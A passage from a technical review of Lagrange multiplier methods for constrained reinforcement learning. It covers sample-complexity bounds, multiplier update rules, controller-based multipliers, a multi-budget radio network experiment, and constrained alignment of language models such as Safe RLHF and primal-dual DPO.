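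Before bounding the largest multiplier in their proof, Buckley and colleagues show that the sum of all the multipliers obeys the same bound. Using the sum directly removes the factor of $m$ from the loss, which is then of order $\Delta/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)$, so $\Delta$ doesn't have to shrink as constraints are added. The strict bound becomes $m\,SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$. With ten constraints of the same margin, this is 10 times the bound for a single constraint, rather than 1,000 times.

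### A bound that does not depend on $m$

Even a factor of $m$ is too pessimistic when there are very many constraints. Suppose the agent estimates the next-state probabilities so well that, for every state and action, the absolute errors add up to at most $\alpha$. A cost between 0 and 1 can total at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from any state onward, so each step adds an error of at most $\alpha/\big(2(1-\gamma)\big)$ to the expected cost. The discounted steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

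$$\big|\hat J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every policy and every such cost at the same time. The estimates are as accurate for a million constraints as for one.

Estimating a distribution over $S$ next states to a total error of $\alpha$ takes about $S/\alpha^2$ samples. Choosing $\alpha$ so that all expected costs are within $\varepsilon$ gives a total of about

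$$\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for relaxed feasibility. The agent only has to solve the estimated CMDP with slightly loosened budgets. For strict feasibility it tightens the budgets instead and estimates costs to within order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, which takes about $S^2A/\big((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$ samples.

So adding constraints increases the number of samples needed only up to a limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the relaxed bound of Buckley and colleagues is the better one while $m$ is below $S/(1-\gamma)$, and beyond that point further constraints need no more data. Their strict bound grows with $m^3$, so it reaches the limit much sooner. With 1,000 states and $\gamma=0.9$, it exceeds the limit from 22 constraints onward. If the agent doesn't know the costs, it has to estimate them as well. But if it observes all $m$ costs on each visit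 to a state, estimating them all to the same accuracy takes only about $\log m$ times as many visits as estimating one.

Research on several rewards has found a similar ceiling. Wu and Braverman (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study an agent that first explores without knowing how much its user cares about each of several objectives. It must then be able to serve any set of weights with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm needs about

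$$\min\{n,S\}\cdot\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes for $n$ objectives, so the cost stops growing once there are as many objectives as states. Multipliers are weights of this kind, with a weight of 1 on the reward and $-\lambda_i$ on each cost. An agent that can serve every set of weights can therefore evaluate the dual function at any multipliers without collecting more data.

### Lower bounds

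The entries in the table are upper bounds, which show how much data is enough for one method. They don't show that a problem with more constraints is harder. Vaswani et al. and Wei et al. prove lower bounds for strict feasibility that grow as $1/\zeta^2$, but only for a single constraint. No lower bound that grows with $m$ seems to be known for CMDPs, and Buckley et al. cite none.

Wu and Braverman have the closest result, and they describe its dependence on the number of objectives as nearly optimal. It doesn't carry over directly, because their agent must prepare for every possible set of weights, while a constrained agent knows its budgets from the start. The constrained agent needs accurate estimates only for policies that could be optimal under those budgets, which may take less data.

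A constrained agent may also be able to ignore most of its constraints. A constraint binds if removing it would let the agent earn more reward. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) describes a method that first identifies a set of binding constraints by estimating the optimal value under different subsets of the constraints and comparing each with the value under all of them. The best visit frequencies then solve a system of linear equations, with one equation for each binding constraint and one balance equation for each state. If only 3 of 1,000 constraints bind, the system contains 3 constraint equations.

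Identifying the binding constraints takes data as well. The estimation error must be less than half the smallest non-zero change in value that leaving out constraints can cause. If some budget reduces the reward by only 0.001, the agent has to estimate values to within 0.0005 to be sure that the budget binds. A large set of constraints is more likely to include one with such a small effect.

### Multiplicative updates

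The method of Buckley and colleagues updates its multipliers without new samples, so the number of updates is separate from the number of samples. Their bounds on the number of updates grow as $m^2$ under relaxed feasibility and $m^4$ under strict feasibility.

The $m^2$ comes from two lengths that each grow as $\sqrt m$. Each multiplier can lie between 0 and $U$, so the best vector of multipliers can be $U\sqrt m$ from the starting point. The vector of $m$ excess costs can have length $\sqrt m/(1-\gamma)$. The number of updates grows as the square of the product of these two lengths, which is proportional to $m^2$.

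The best multipliers in a CMDP have a bounded sum, however many there are, so the algorithm can search only vectors whose entries add up to at most some $\Lambda$. Searching this smaller region takes fewer updates. Vaswani and colleagues note that their proof doesn't need the usual additive update. It holds for any update rule whose *dual regret* grows slowly enough, which means that over many rounds the rule's multipliers do almost as well as the best fixed ones.

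A *multiplicative update* has this property and suits a cap on the sum. It keeps a weight $w_i$ for each constraint, which starts at 1, and changes it according to the excess cost $g_i=J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i$:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta g_i},\qquad \lambda_i=\Lambda\,\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

When a cost is over budget, the update multiplies its weight by a factor greater than 1. The multipliers add up to at most $\Lambda$, and the constant 1 in the denominator lets them all fall towards zero when every cost is under budget.

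The proof follows the total weight $W=1+\sum_j w_j$. Let $G=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the largest possible size of $g_i$. One update multiplies $W$ by at most

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{\Lambda}\sum_i\lambda_i g_i+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{2}\Big).$$

The total starts at $m+1$ and is always larger than any single weight, and after $T$ updates $w_i$ is $e^{\eta\sum_t g_{i,t}}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\eta$ gives, for every constraint,

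$$\frac{\Lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T g_{i,t}\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_j\lambda_{j,t}\,g_{j,t}+E,\qquad E=\Lambda G\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(m+1)}{T}} .$$

Each round's policy is the best one for that round's multipliers, so $\sum_j\lambda_{j,t}g_{j,t}\le J_r(\pi_t)-P^\star$, where $P^\star$ is the constrained optimum. The right-hand side is therefore at most the averaged policy's reward minus $P^\star$, plus $E$. Because $W$ is also at least 1, the same inequality holds with 0 on the left, so the averaged policy's reward is at least $P^\star-E$. If the averaged policy's worst violation is $v$, its reward is at most $P^\star+v\sum_i\lambda_i^\star$. Combining the inequalities gives $v\le E/\big(\Lambda-\sum_i\lambda_i^\star\big)$.

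The number of constraints, $m$, appears only in $\ln(m+1)$. An additive update with the same cap on the sum of the multipliers gives $\Lambda G\sqrt{m/T}$ instead of $E$. The next table compares how many updates are enough to keep both the loss of reward and the violation below 0.1 when $\gamma=0.9$. In these comparisons, the best multipliers add up to 1, and either each multiplier or their sum is capped at 2.

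| Constraints | Cap on each multiplier, additive | Cap on the sum, additive | Cap on the sum, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 | 40,000 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 32 million | 400,000 | 190,000 |
| 100 | 3.2 billion | 4 million | 370,000 |

The column with a cap on each multiplier uses a formula from Buckley and colleagues that has looser constants. The growth down each column therefore matters more than the difference between columns in the top row.

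Multiplicative updates don't remove the factor of $m$ from the sample bound of Buckley and colleagues, because the proof would still have to cover a grid in $m$ dimensions. They do save data when each update uses fresh samples. If an agent runs new episodes to measure its costs before every update, it gets all $m$ measurements from the same episodes, so the number of episodes spent measuring costs also grows only as $\log m$. The agent still needs data to find the best policy at each set of multipliers. In the setting of Le and colleagues, each update uses a new problem instance. For 100 constraints whose best multipliers add up to at most 1, gradient ascent needs 40,000 instances for an error of 0.1, while multiplicative updates would need about 3,700.

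### More constraints and a smaller margin

Under strict feasibility, adding constraints can also indirectly increase the number of samples needed, by reducing the margin by which a policy can satisfy all of them. Suppose a robot has to visit $m$ hospital wards and spend at least a share $1/(2m)$ of its time in each. The most cautious policy divides its time equally, so it spends $1/m$ in each ward and exceeds every requirement by $1/(2m)$, which is the Slater margin per step.

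Strict feasibility multiplies the relaxed bound by the inverse square of this margin, even after removing the unnecessary $m^2$ from the proof of Buckley and colleagues. In this example the factor is $4m^2$:

| Wards | Margin per step | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 40,000 |

The proven lower bound in $\zeta$ is for one constraint with a small margin, so it doesn't establish that this robot needs so much data. A new constraint can leave the margin unchanged if the most cautious policy already satisfies it comfortably.

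Relaxed feasibility avoids the problem because the permitted violation provides a margin. Buckley and colleagues loosen every budget by $3\varepsilon/8$ in the estimated problem, so the best policy for the original budgets satisfies the loosened ones with about that much to spare. This margin limits the size of the multipliers however small $\zeta$ is.

A designer who wants strict feasibility needs a rough estimate of the margin, because it determines how far the algorithm tightens the budgets. Vaswani and colleagues show that about $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2\big)$ further queries are enough to estimate the margin to within a factor of two. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about a ten-thousandth of the bound for strict feasibility, ignoring constants. Underestimating the margin is safe but makes the algorithm collect more data than necessary.

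### Many constraints with a few parameters

Some problems have too many constraints to learn each multiplier separately. For example, a hospital might set a noise limit for each of 1,000 rooms. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) proposed a *multiplier model* for such problems in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*. The model is trained to predict each constraint's multiplier from a list of features that describe the constraint. The paper's guarantees that the solution approximately satisfies the constraints depend on how flexible the model is.

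A linear model shows why flexibility matters. Suppose the multiplier for room $i$ is $\lambda_i=\theta_1+\theta_2b_i$, where $b_i$ is 1 if patients sleep in the room and 0 otherwise. The penalty in the Lagrangian is then

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(J_{c_i}-d_i)\;=\;\theta_1\sum_i(J_{c_i}-d_i)+\theta_2\sum_i b_i\,(J_{c_i}-d_i).$$

This is the Lagrangian of a problem with two constraints, one on the total noise in all rooms and one on the total noise in bedrooms. Learning two parameters is easy, but the robot can wake the patients in one bedroom every night if it is quiet enough in the others. In a linear model, fewer parameters mean the multipliers enforce fewer constraints. To protect every room, the model must be able to raise one room's multiplier without raising the rest.

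### A multiplier for every state

Limits that apply in every state create infinitely many constraints when the state space is continuous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network with parameters $w$ to output a multiplier $\lambda_w(x)$ for each state $x$. They require $F^\pi(x)\le0$ for every possible starting state, where $F^\pi(x)$ measures the danger ahead under policy $\pi$, for example as the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow. They argue that a single multiplier for all states tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough near hazards.

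An earlier multiplier network, called FAC, oscillated during training. Its update was ordinary gradient ascent on the parameters:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[F^\pi(x)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(x)\big].$$

This differs from raising each state's multiplier in proportion to its own violation, because all states share the same parameters. Suppose a network with one parameter, $w$, gives a multiplier of $w$ at the top of a staircase and $0.8w$ in the corridor beside it, and the step size is 1. A violation of 0.5 at the staircase then raises the staircase multiplier by 0.5 and the corridor multiplier by 0.4, although the robot did nothing unsafe in the corridor.

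Zhang and colleagues also describe the opposite error. Once the robot has learned to avoid the staircase, its recent data contain few states near the staircase. Training on other states can then erase the high multiplier there, and the robot may go back. Both errors add to the usual delay before the multipliers respond to a change in the policy.

Their method sets a target for each state and trains the network to match the targets by minimising the squared error:

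$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{0,\;\lambda_w(x)+\rho F^\pi(x)\}.$$

The number $\rho$ is also the strength of the quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian. The penalty discourages a violation before the multiplier has had time to rise. If the typical violation is above $1/\rho$ after an update, the algorithm multiplies $\rho$ by a constant, up to a fixed maximum. It also updates the multiplier network less often than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each change in the multipliers.

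The penalty also stops the switching in the earlier problem with two actions, where only action A has a reward and a cost, both equal to 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best probability of A is now

$$p=0.5+\frac{1-\lambda}{\rho},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Starting from $\lambda=0$ with $\rho=4$, the agent plays A with probability 0.75. Its excess cost is 0.25, so the new multiplier is $0+4\times0.25=1$, which is the correct value. The agent then plays A exactly half the time, and nothing changes after that. Each multiplier now has a single best policy, so there are no ties left to cause switching.

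Zhang and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that the multipliers converge and that every limit of the policies is optimal. Every policy update must find an exact optimum, the network must be able to match its targets exactly, and the reward must be concave in the policy and the danger $F^\pi$ convex. Expected reward in an ordinary Markov decision process isn't concave in the policy, as the example of the robot that takes a lift and then turns left showed. Rewriting the problem in terms of visit frequencies normally solves this, but Zhang and colleagues say that the approach is hard to extend to infinitely many multipliers.

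The proof also assumes that optimal multipliers exist. In the implementation, $F^\pi$ is an expected total of non-negative costs, so it can never be below its limit of zero and there is no Slater margin. Without that margin, optimal multipliers can fail to exist even when the reward is concave and the cost is convex. Suppose an agent chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, receives reward $p$ and must satisfy $p^2\le0$. For any multiplier $\lambda$ above 1/2, the agent chooses the positive value $p=1/(2\lambda)$. The violation shrinks as $\lambda$ rises, but no finite $\lambda$ removes it. A measure of danger that can be negative, such as how close the agent comes to the boundary of the safe region, could leave a margin.

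The theorem doesn't show how many samples are needed to learn a multiplier for every state. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined their method with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that it was safer, earned higher returns and trained more steadily than existing safe reinforcement learning methods. The learned multipliers also identified risky states.

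## How learned multipliers behave in experiments

Most of the assumptions behind the guarantees fail for agents built from deep neural networks, so only experiments can show how much of the theory still applies to them. The network can't represent every policy, training stops well short of the best policy for the current multipliers, and the cost estimates come from small batches of episodes.

### PPO with a learned multiplier

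Most experiments start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the policy usually does from each state. An action's *advantage* is its outcome minus this estimate, and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Once an action's probability has changed by more than about 20%, pushing it further doesn't improve PPO's objective, so one batch can't change the policy very far.

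PPO-Lagrangian adds a second advantage for cost and trains the policy on

$$\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$

The division keeps the policy updates at a similar size when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda=9$, cost gets 90% of the weight and reward 10%. The usual update adjusts $\lambda$ after each batch, using the batch's average episode cost.

### Late reactions and overshoot

The multiplier reacts late because it is a running total of past excess costs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as an *integral controller*, a term from control engineering. The total keeps growing until the cost is back at the budget, so the multiplier is highest just when the agent needs no further correction. It falls only while the cost is below the budget.

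The result appears in a simple model where the budget is 25 and the right multiplier is 1. In each round, the multiplier first rises by 0.02 for each unit of cost over the budget. The policy then adapts gradually, with its cost falling by 5 for each unit the multiplier is above 1, or rising by 5 for each unit below 1. Training starts with a cost of 45 and a multiplier of 0.

| Round | Multiplier, running total only | Cost | Multiplier, with proportional term | Cost |
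|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 48.7 | 1.54 | 41.3 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 23.0 | 1.61 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 1.4 | 0.81 | 19.7 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 22.4 | 0.80 | 26.0 |
| 22 | 0.70 | 40.6 | 1.06 | 26.7 |

With the running total alone, the multiplier peaks at 2.5 in round 7, when the cost has just dropped below the budget. The cost then falls almost to zero, the multiplier falls after it, and the cost climbs back to about 41. After that, the cost swings between roughly 9 and 41 indefinitely. The last two columns show the effect of adding 0.04 times the current excess to the running total. The multiplier then rises before the total has built up and falls as soon as the cost does, so the swings die out.

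Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced this repair to safe reinforcement learning in 2020. Their PID method, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller, sets

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big\{0,\;K_P\,g_t+K_I\sum_{k\le t}g_k+K_D\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\Big\},\qquad g_t=J_c(\pi_t)-d .$$

The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within budget. The designer has to choose the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, and Zhang and colleagues object that gains that work on one task often fail on another.

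Noise is a separate problem. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* that a running total also adds up the errors in the cost estimates. If each batch has 20 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 50, the batch average is typically off by about 11. With a step size of 0.01 and nothing pulling the multiplier back, the accumulated error after 100 updates is about 1.1, as large as the correct multiplier in the example.

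Counting only positive excesses doesn't help. With the same noise and a true cost exactly at the budget, the positive part of the error averages about 4.5, so the multiplier would rise by about 0.045 per update on average and never fall. Liu and colleagues instead keep two multipliers per constraint. The policy trains on $\max\{0,\,u+\rho g\}$, which includes the full effect of the latest excess $g$, and the stored multiplier $u$ then moves only part of the way towards that value. With $u=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, an excess of 10 raises the policy's multiplier to 3, but if the stored multiplier moves a fifth of the way, it rises only to 2.2. In their experiments, which cover optimisation, resource allocation and fair ranking but not reinforcement learning, this method gave steadier multipliers and smaller violations than standard updates.

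### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang and colleagues use a different controller, *active disturbance rejection control*, which Han introduced in 1998. It treats everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost, including noise and policy changes, as one unknown disturbance. A small estimator infers this disturbance from recent costs, and the controller adjusts the multiplier to compensate.

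The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target $r(t)$ that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly:

$$r(t)=d+(x_0-d)\,e^{-c_rt}+\big(\dot x_0+c_r(x_0-d)\big)\,t\,e^{-c_rt},$$

where $x_0$ is the initial cost, $\dot x_0$ its initial rate of change and $c_r$ the speed of tightening. If the cost starts at 65 without a trend, the budget is 25 and $c_r=0.1$, the target is 54 after 10 units of time, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. The multiplier therefore never faces a sudden gap of 40.

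With $e=J_c-r$ as the distance from the target, the full update is

$$\lambda_t=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\!\int_0^t\! e\,d\tau-\ddot r .$$

Here $k_p$ and $k_d$ are gains, and $\omega$ sets how fast the estimator adapts. (The model behind this formula is printed with a sign error that makes a higher multiplier push costs up, but the corrected model gives the same update.) Zhang and colleagues present PID as a special case. The formula also shows that their own rule is a PID rule with linked gains once the target has reached the budget. The new parts are the moving target and a procedure that sets $\omega$ during training from the observed costs.

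The experiments used simulated robots that have to reach a goal, push a box, press buttons or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the budget, with the average episode cost in brackets, for PPO with five random seeds. The reported figures imply a budget of 25.

| Task | Standard multiplier | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
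| Car, buttons | 90% (84) | 85% (69) | 50% (34) |
| Car, circle | 47% (34) | 53% (31) | 21% (19) |
| Racecar, goal | 81% (54) | 72% (49) | 47% (30) |
| Racecar, push | 58% (36) | 71% (50) | 47% (29) |

The new method, which uses disturbance rejection, did best on all four tasks. PID broke the budget more often than the standard multiplier on two of them. But even with the new method, the average cost over training exceeded the budget on three tasks, so the agents didn't meet the weakest safety standard while they learned. The results also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points for most violation rates.

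The paper's headline reductions, 74% in the violation rate and 67% in the average cost, match one comparison with PID on the racecar goal task, at the best of three tested values of $k_p$. Across the four tasks in the table, the violation rate was 33% to 60% lower than with PID. The method was also less robust to the choice of $k_p$ than the paper claims. The violation rate was 20% at $k_p=0.01$, 33% at 0.1 and 70% at 1, against 79% for PID. Removing the moving target raised the rate from 33% to 65%, so much of the benefit comes from a gentler start, which a designer could add to any multiplier method.

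Other learning algorithms gave less consistent results. With DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored past experience, at least 98% of the car's episodes on the button task exceeded the budget with each of the three updates. On the racecar's button task, TD3 exceeded the budget in 84% of episodes with disturbance rejection and in 72% with the standard multiplier.

Elsewhere, part of the improvement comes from more cautious policies. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, disturbance rejection cut PPO's violation rate from 40% under PID to 17%, but reward fell by 15%. With TRPO, an older relative of PPO, the violation rate fell from 39% to 1% and reward fell by 25%; the average cost was only 12. On a swimming robot, however, the final TRPO policy had a lower violation rate than under PID (12% instead of 38%) and earned more reward.

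### A radio network with 23 budgets

These benchmarks have one cost each. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) simulates a mobile phone network with 23 budgets, one for each of its 3 base stations and 20 moving users, over 10,000 time slots. Each station has enough energy to be active in 60% of the slots, and an active station serves one user at a time. Each user may switch between stations, a *handover*, at most 149 times. The budgets are coupled because a handover happens only when a user requests a new station and that station agrees to serve the user.

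The goal is fast service for every user throughout the run. Jeong and colleagues divide the run into windows of 1,000 slots, take the logarithm of each user's average data rate in each window, and sum over users. The logarithm heavily penalises any window in which a user gets no service. Measured over the whole run instead, a simple rule that always serves the strongest signals looked as good as several trained agents, even though it used up the energy early and left 40% of the slots without any active station.

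The agents learn with HAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. All users share one policy network and all stations share another. Jeong and colleagues compare two ways to price the budgets:

- **Multipliers.** Each budget has a multiplier that stays constant during an episode and updates after it.
- **Virtual queues.** Each budget has a counter that starts every episode at zero. In each slot it adds the amount used, subtracts the amount that an even pace would allow and never goes below zero. The counter's current value is the price, and the agents observe it.

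A virtual queue is a multiplier with a step size of 1 that updates 10,000 times per episode and then resets. Like the state-augmented policies described earlier, it lets the agent react to how much of its constraint budget it has already used.

Neither multiplier keeps every run within its budgets, so Jeong and colleagues masked actions when they tested the agents. A station without enough energy had to switch off, and a user with no handovers left could request only the last station that served it. They left the masks off during training so that the agents could learn from violations. When they removed the masks during testing too, at least 96% of runs broke some budget under every learned method. This rate is high partly because a run counts if it breaks any one of the 23 budgets. If each budget held independently in 87% of runs, all 23 would hold together in only 4%. Still, multipliers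 control only the average cost, not the cost of each run.

Masking guarantees the totals but doesn't control when a station uses its energy. A station that uses it too fast has to stay off at the end, so the multipliers still determine service quality. Jeong and colleagues trained each combination of reward and multiplier with five seeds. Higher (less negative) utility is better.

| Reward in each slot | Price | Training episodes | Slots with no active station | Windowed utility |
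|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of current rate | multipliers | 30 | 14.4% | −29.2 |
| | queues | 10 | 27.2% | −50.7 |
| Rate weighted by past service deficit | multipliers | 70 | 4.6% | −26.9 |
| | queues | 10 | 7.6% | −25.9 |
| Rate relative to average over the run | multipliers | 70 | 8.8% | −26.2 |
| | queues | 10 | 10.4% | −25.6 |
| Rate relative to average in the window | multipliers | 70 | 7.3% | −25.8 |
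| | queues | 10 | 9.0% | −23.0 |

For the last three rewards, the differences in utility between multipliers and queues are not statistically significant. Multipliers took clearly longer to train, at 70 episodes, or 700,000 slots, compared with 10 episodes for queues.

Learned multipliers helped under the first reward, which penalizes each user without service by about 7 per slot. This makes switching a station on worth far more than under the other rewards. The multipliers adjusted to this larger scale. The queues' weights, which depend only on past use, stayed too low for too long, and the stations ran out of energy.

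An active slot uses 0.1 units of energy, and using the energy budget evenly allows 0.06 per slot, so the queue rises by 0.04 per active slot. The learned energy multipliers settled at about 40 after 25 to 30 episodes, and a queue needs 1,000 consecutive active slots to reach the same value. This delay does little harm in a run of 10,000 slots, but in a run of 2,000 the budget allows a station only 1,200 active slots, and the delay takes up 1,000 of them. Scaling the queue by 8 cuts the delay to 125 slots.

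Jeong and colleagues tested both effects with the windowed reward. The table gives the share of slots with no active station and, in brackets, the windowed utility.

| Condition | Multipliers | Queues | Queues, price × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% (−25.8) | 9.0% (−23.0) | 5.3% (−21.8) |
| Energy for 50% of slots | 7.3% (−24.9) | 17.2% (−28.0) | 8.4% (−22.5) |
| 2,000 slots | 5.4% (−23.4) | 16.4% (−25.4) | 8.3% (−23.7) |

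Tighter budgets and shorter runs hurt the unscaled queues but not the multipliers, which apply the learned penalty from the first slot. Scaling the queue penalty removed most of the gap between the two methods. It also brings back a tuning problem, because the best factor depends on the reward, and the 10 training episodes don't include the runs needed to find it. The multipliers also have step sizes to set, which were 1,000 for energy and either 10 or 500 for handovers, depending on the reward.

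The agents trained with multipliers also used energy more evenly, in 53% to 54% of slots, though they left part of the allowance unused. Under the deficit-weighted reward, however, they used handovers faster than an even pace for the first 8,000 slots. A constant multiplier penalizes a handover equally at any time, so it gives the agent no reason to save handovers for later.

Seventy episodes were enough for 23 multipliers, which is encouraging for the sample cost of many constraints. Every episode measures all 23 costs at once, as in the theory of multiplicative updates, where the number of measurements grows only with the logarithm of $m$. However, the experiment doesn't test this growth. Jeong and colleagues enlarged the network to 9 stations and 60 users, which makes 69 budgets, but they tested this larger network only with queues. They also loosened the handover limit from 1.5% to 7%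 of slots as the network grew.

### Language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a Lagrange multiplier to train a language model, treating the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Human annotators compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. One network learns a reward $r$ from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost $c$ from the harm comparisons. PPO then trains the language model on $r-\lambda c$, while the multiplier $\lambda$ rises whenever the average cost exceeds its limit.

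The limit applies to the average over prompts and responses. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) also limit the average in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, and they note that a limit on every possible response would be hard to enforce with neural networks.

Their own method trains two models instead of three. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. First, DPO on the helpfulness comparisons gives a model $\pi_r$. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the best safe model is then

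$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, one more unit of cost makes a response $e^2\approx7.4$ times less likely relative to the alternatives. Solving this equation for $c$ expresses the difference in cost between two responses through the two models' probabilities. The harm comparisons can therefore train $\pi$ directly, with no cost network.

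In theory, the algorithm repeats this training with an updated $\lambda$ each round, asks people to label fresh responses as safe or unsafe, and returns the averaged policy. Du and colleagues prove that this policy approaches the optimum and the cost limit. But their error bound grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

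The experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned mostly with fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A further version started from the model with $\lambda=2$ and updated the multiplier using an existing cost network. The test prompts came from the held-out part of the same safety dataset and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, both versions had a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores than the other methods. On the safety dataset, Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, did better still. The scores came from reward and cost networks released by the Safe RLHF project, which may favour its own model. They are also averages, so they don't show how often a response was harmful.

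Training a language model on a weighted sum of scores for several requirements can improve the easy ones at the expense of the rest. Lu and Jiang (2026) studied this in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* with nine weighting methods, one of which learns a Lagrange multiplier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, weighting accuracy, clarity and brevity equally. It ended with 36% accuracy on test problems, compared with 54% for a model trained on accuracy alone, and its responses shrank from 989 to 113 tokens (word pieces).

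Lu and Jiang derive when a small update hurts a requirement. If training raises a score $s$, the average of any other quantity changes in proportion to its covariance with $s$ across the model's responses. Applied to the priced reward $s=r-\sum_j\lambda_jc_j$, this gives the change in cost $i$ for a small step $\eta$:

$$\Delta J_{c_i}\approx\eta\Big[\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,r)-\lambda_i\operatorname{Var}(c_i)-\sum_{j\ne i}\lambda_j\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\Big].$$

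A multiplier always pushes its own cost down, but it pushes another cost up if the two are negatively correlated. Suppose both costs have variance 1, $\operatorname{Cov}(c_1,r)=0.5$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(c_1,c_2)=-0.6$. With both multipliers at 1, the bracket for the first cost is $0.5-1+0.6=0.1$, so that cost rises despite its own multiplier. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 1.2 changes the bracket to $-0.1$, and the cost falls.

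The formula also shows why rare harms are hard to reduce with this kind of training. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, the variance of the harm is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when half are harmful, so the same multiplier has about 1/250 of the effect per update. However, covariances describe one small step and don't predict a whole training run. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 50% to 36% even though its covariance with the score was almost never negative.

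The clearest test of the multiplier method used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Lu and Jiang held back a fifth of the prompts for testing and scored each response from 0 to 1 on three requirements, including helpfulness and conciseness. The helpfulness score rises with length up to 150 words. A response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average training response so far. The multiplier method had to keep the conciseness score at 0.85 or above.

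| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Fixed weights, 55% on helpfulness | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| COVER | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| COVER's average weights, fixed | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The model trained with a learned multiplier followed the most instructions but missed its constraint by a wide margin, while a model trained with fixed weights and no constraint met it. This failure is hard to interpret because conciseness is measured against a running average of response length. If a model's typical length stops changing, the average gradually catches up, and roughly half the responses are then longer than average unless a few very long ones raise the average. A model may therefore have to keep shortening its answers to hold its conciseness at 0.85.

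### Fixed or learned multipliers

The last two rows of the table compare weights that change during training with fixed ones. COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, raises the weight of a requirement whose covariance with the training signal gets too low. It isn't a Lagrange multiplier, because it sets no budgets and never lowers a weight before rescaling. When COVER's average weights were held fixed throughout training, the model followed fewer instructions but was more helpful. Lu and Jiang conclude that the timing of the changes matters. The gap of 0.04 in instructions followed is about twice the standard deviation over three seeds, so the evidence is modest.

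Du and colleagues report a large gain from updating the multiplier instead of fixing it at 2. But the version with the updated multiplier also had extra training time and a cost network that the version with the fixed multiplier lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the multiplier.

Fixed penalties avoid the feedback loop that causes oscillation, because they leave an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward doesn't change during training. They also remove the need to measure costs during training to update a multiplier. Beutler and Ross proved that, with a single constraint, the cost of the optimal policy never rises as the multiplier increases. If each training run comes close to the best policy, a designer can therefore find a good multiplier by repeatedly halving the range. Seven runs narrow a multiplier between 0 and 10 to an interval of width 0.08.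 The runs also show how much reward the designer gives up for each level of safety.

A fixed penalty is not tied to the budget, though. If the designer changes the reward, the same penalty gives a different cost, as happened with the queues in the radio network when the prices were not adjusted. Liu and colleagues note that the right penalty weight also depends on the current model and the data, both of which change during training. A strong penalty that suits the final policy may keep an untrained agent from exploring at all.

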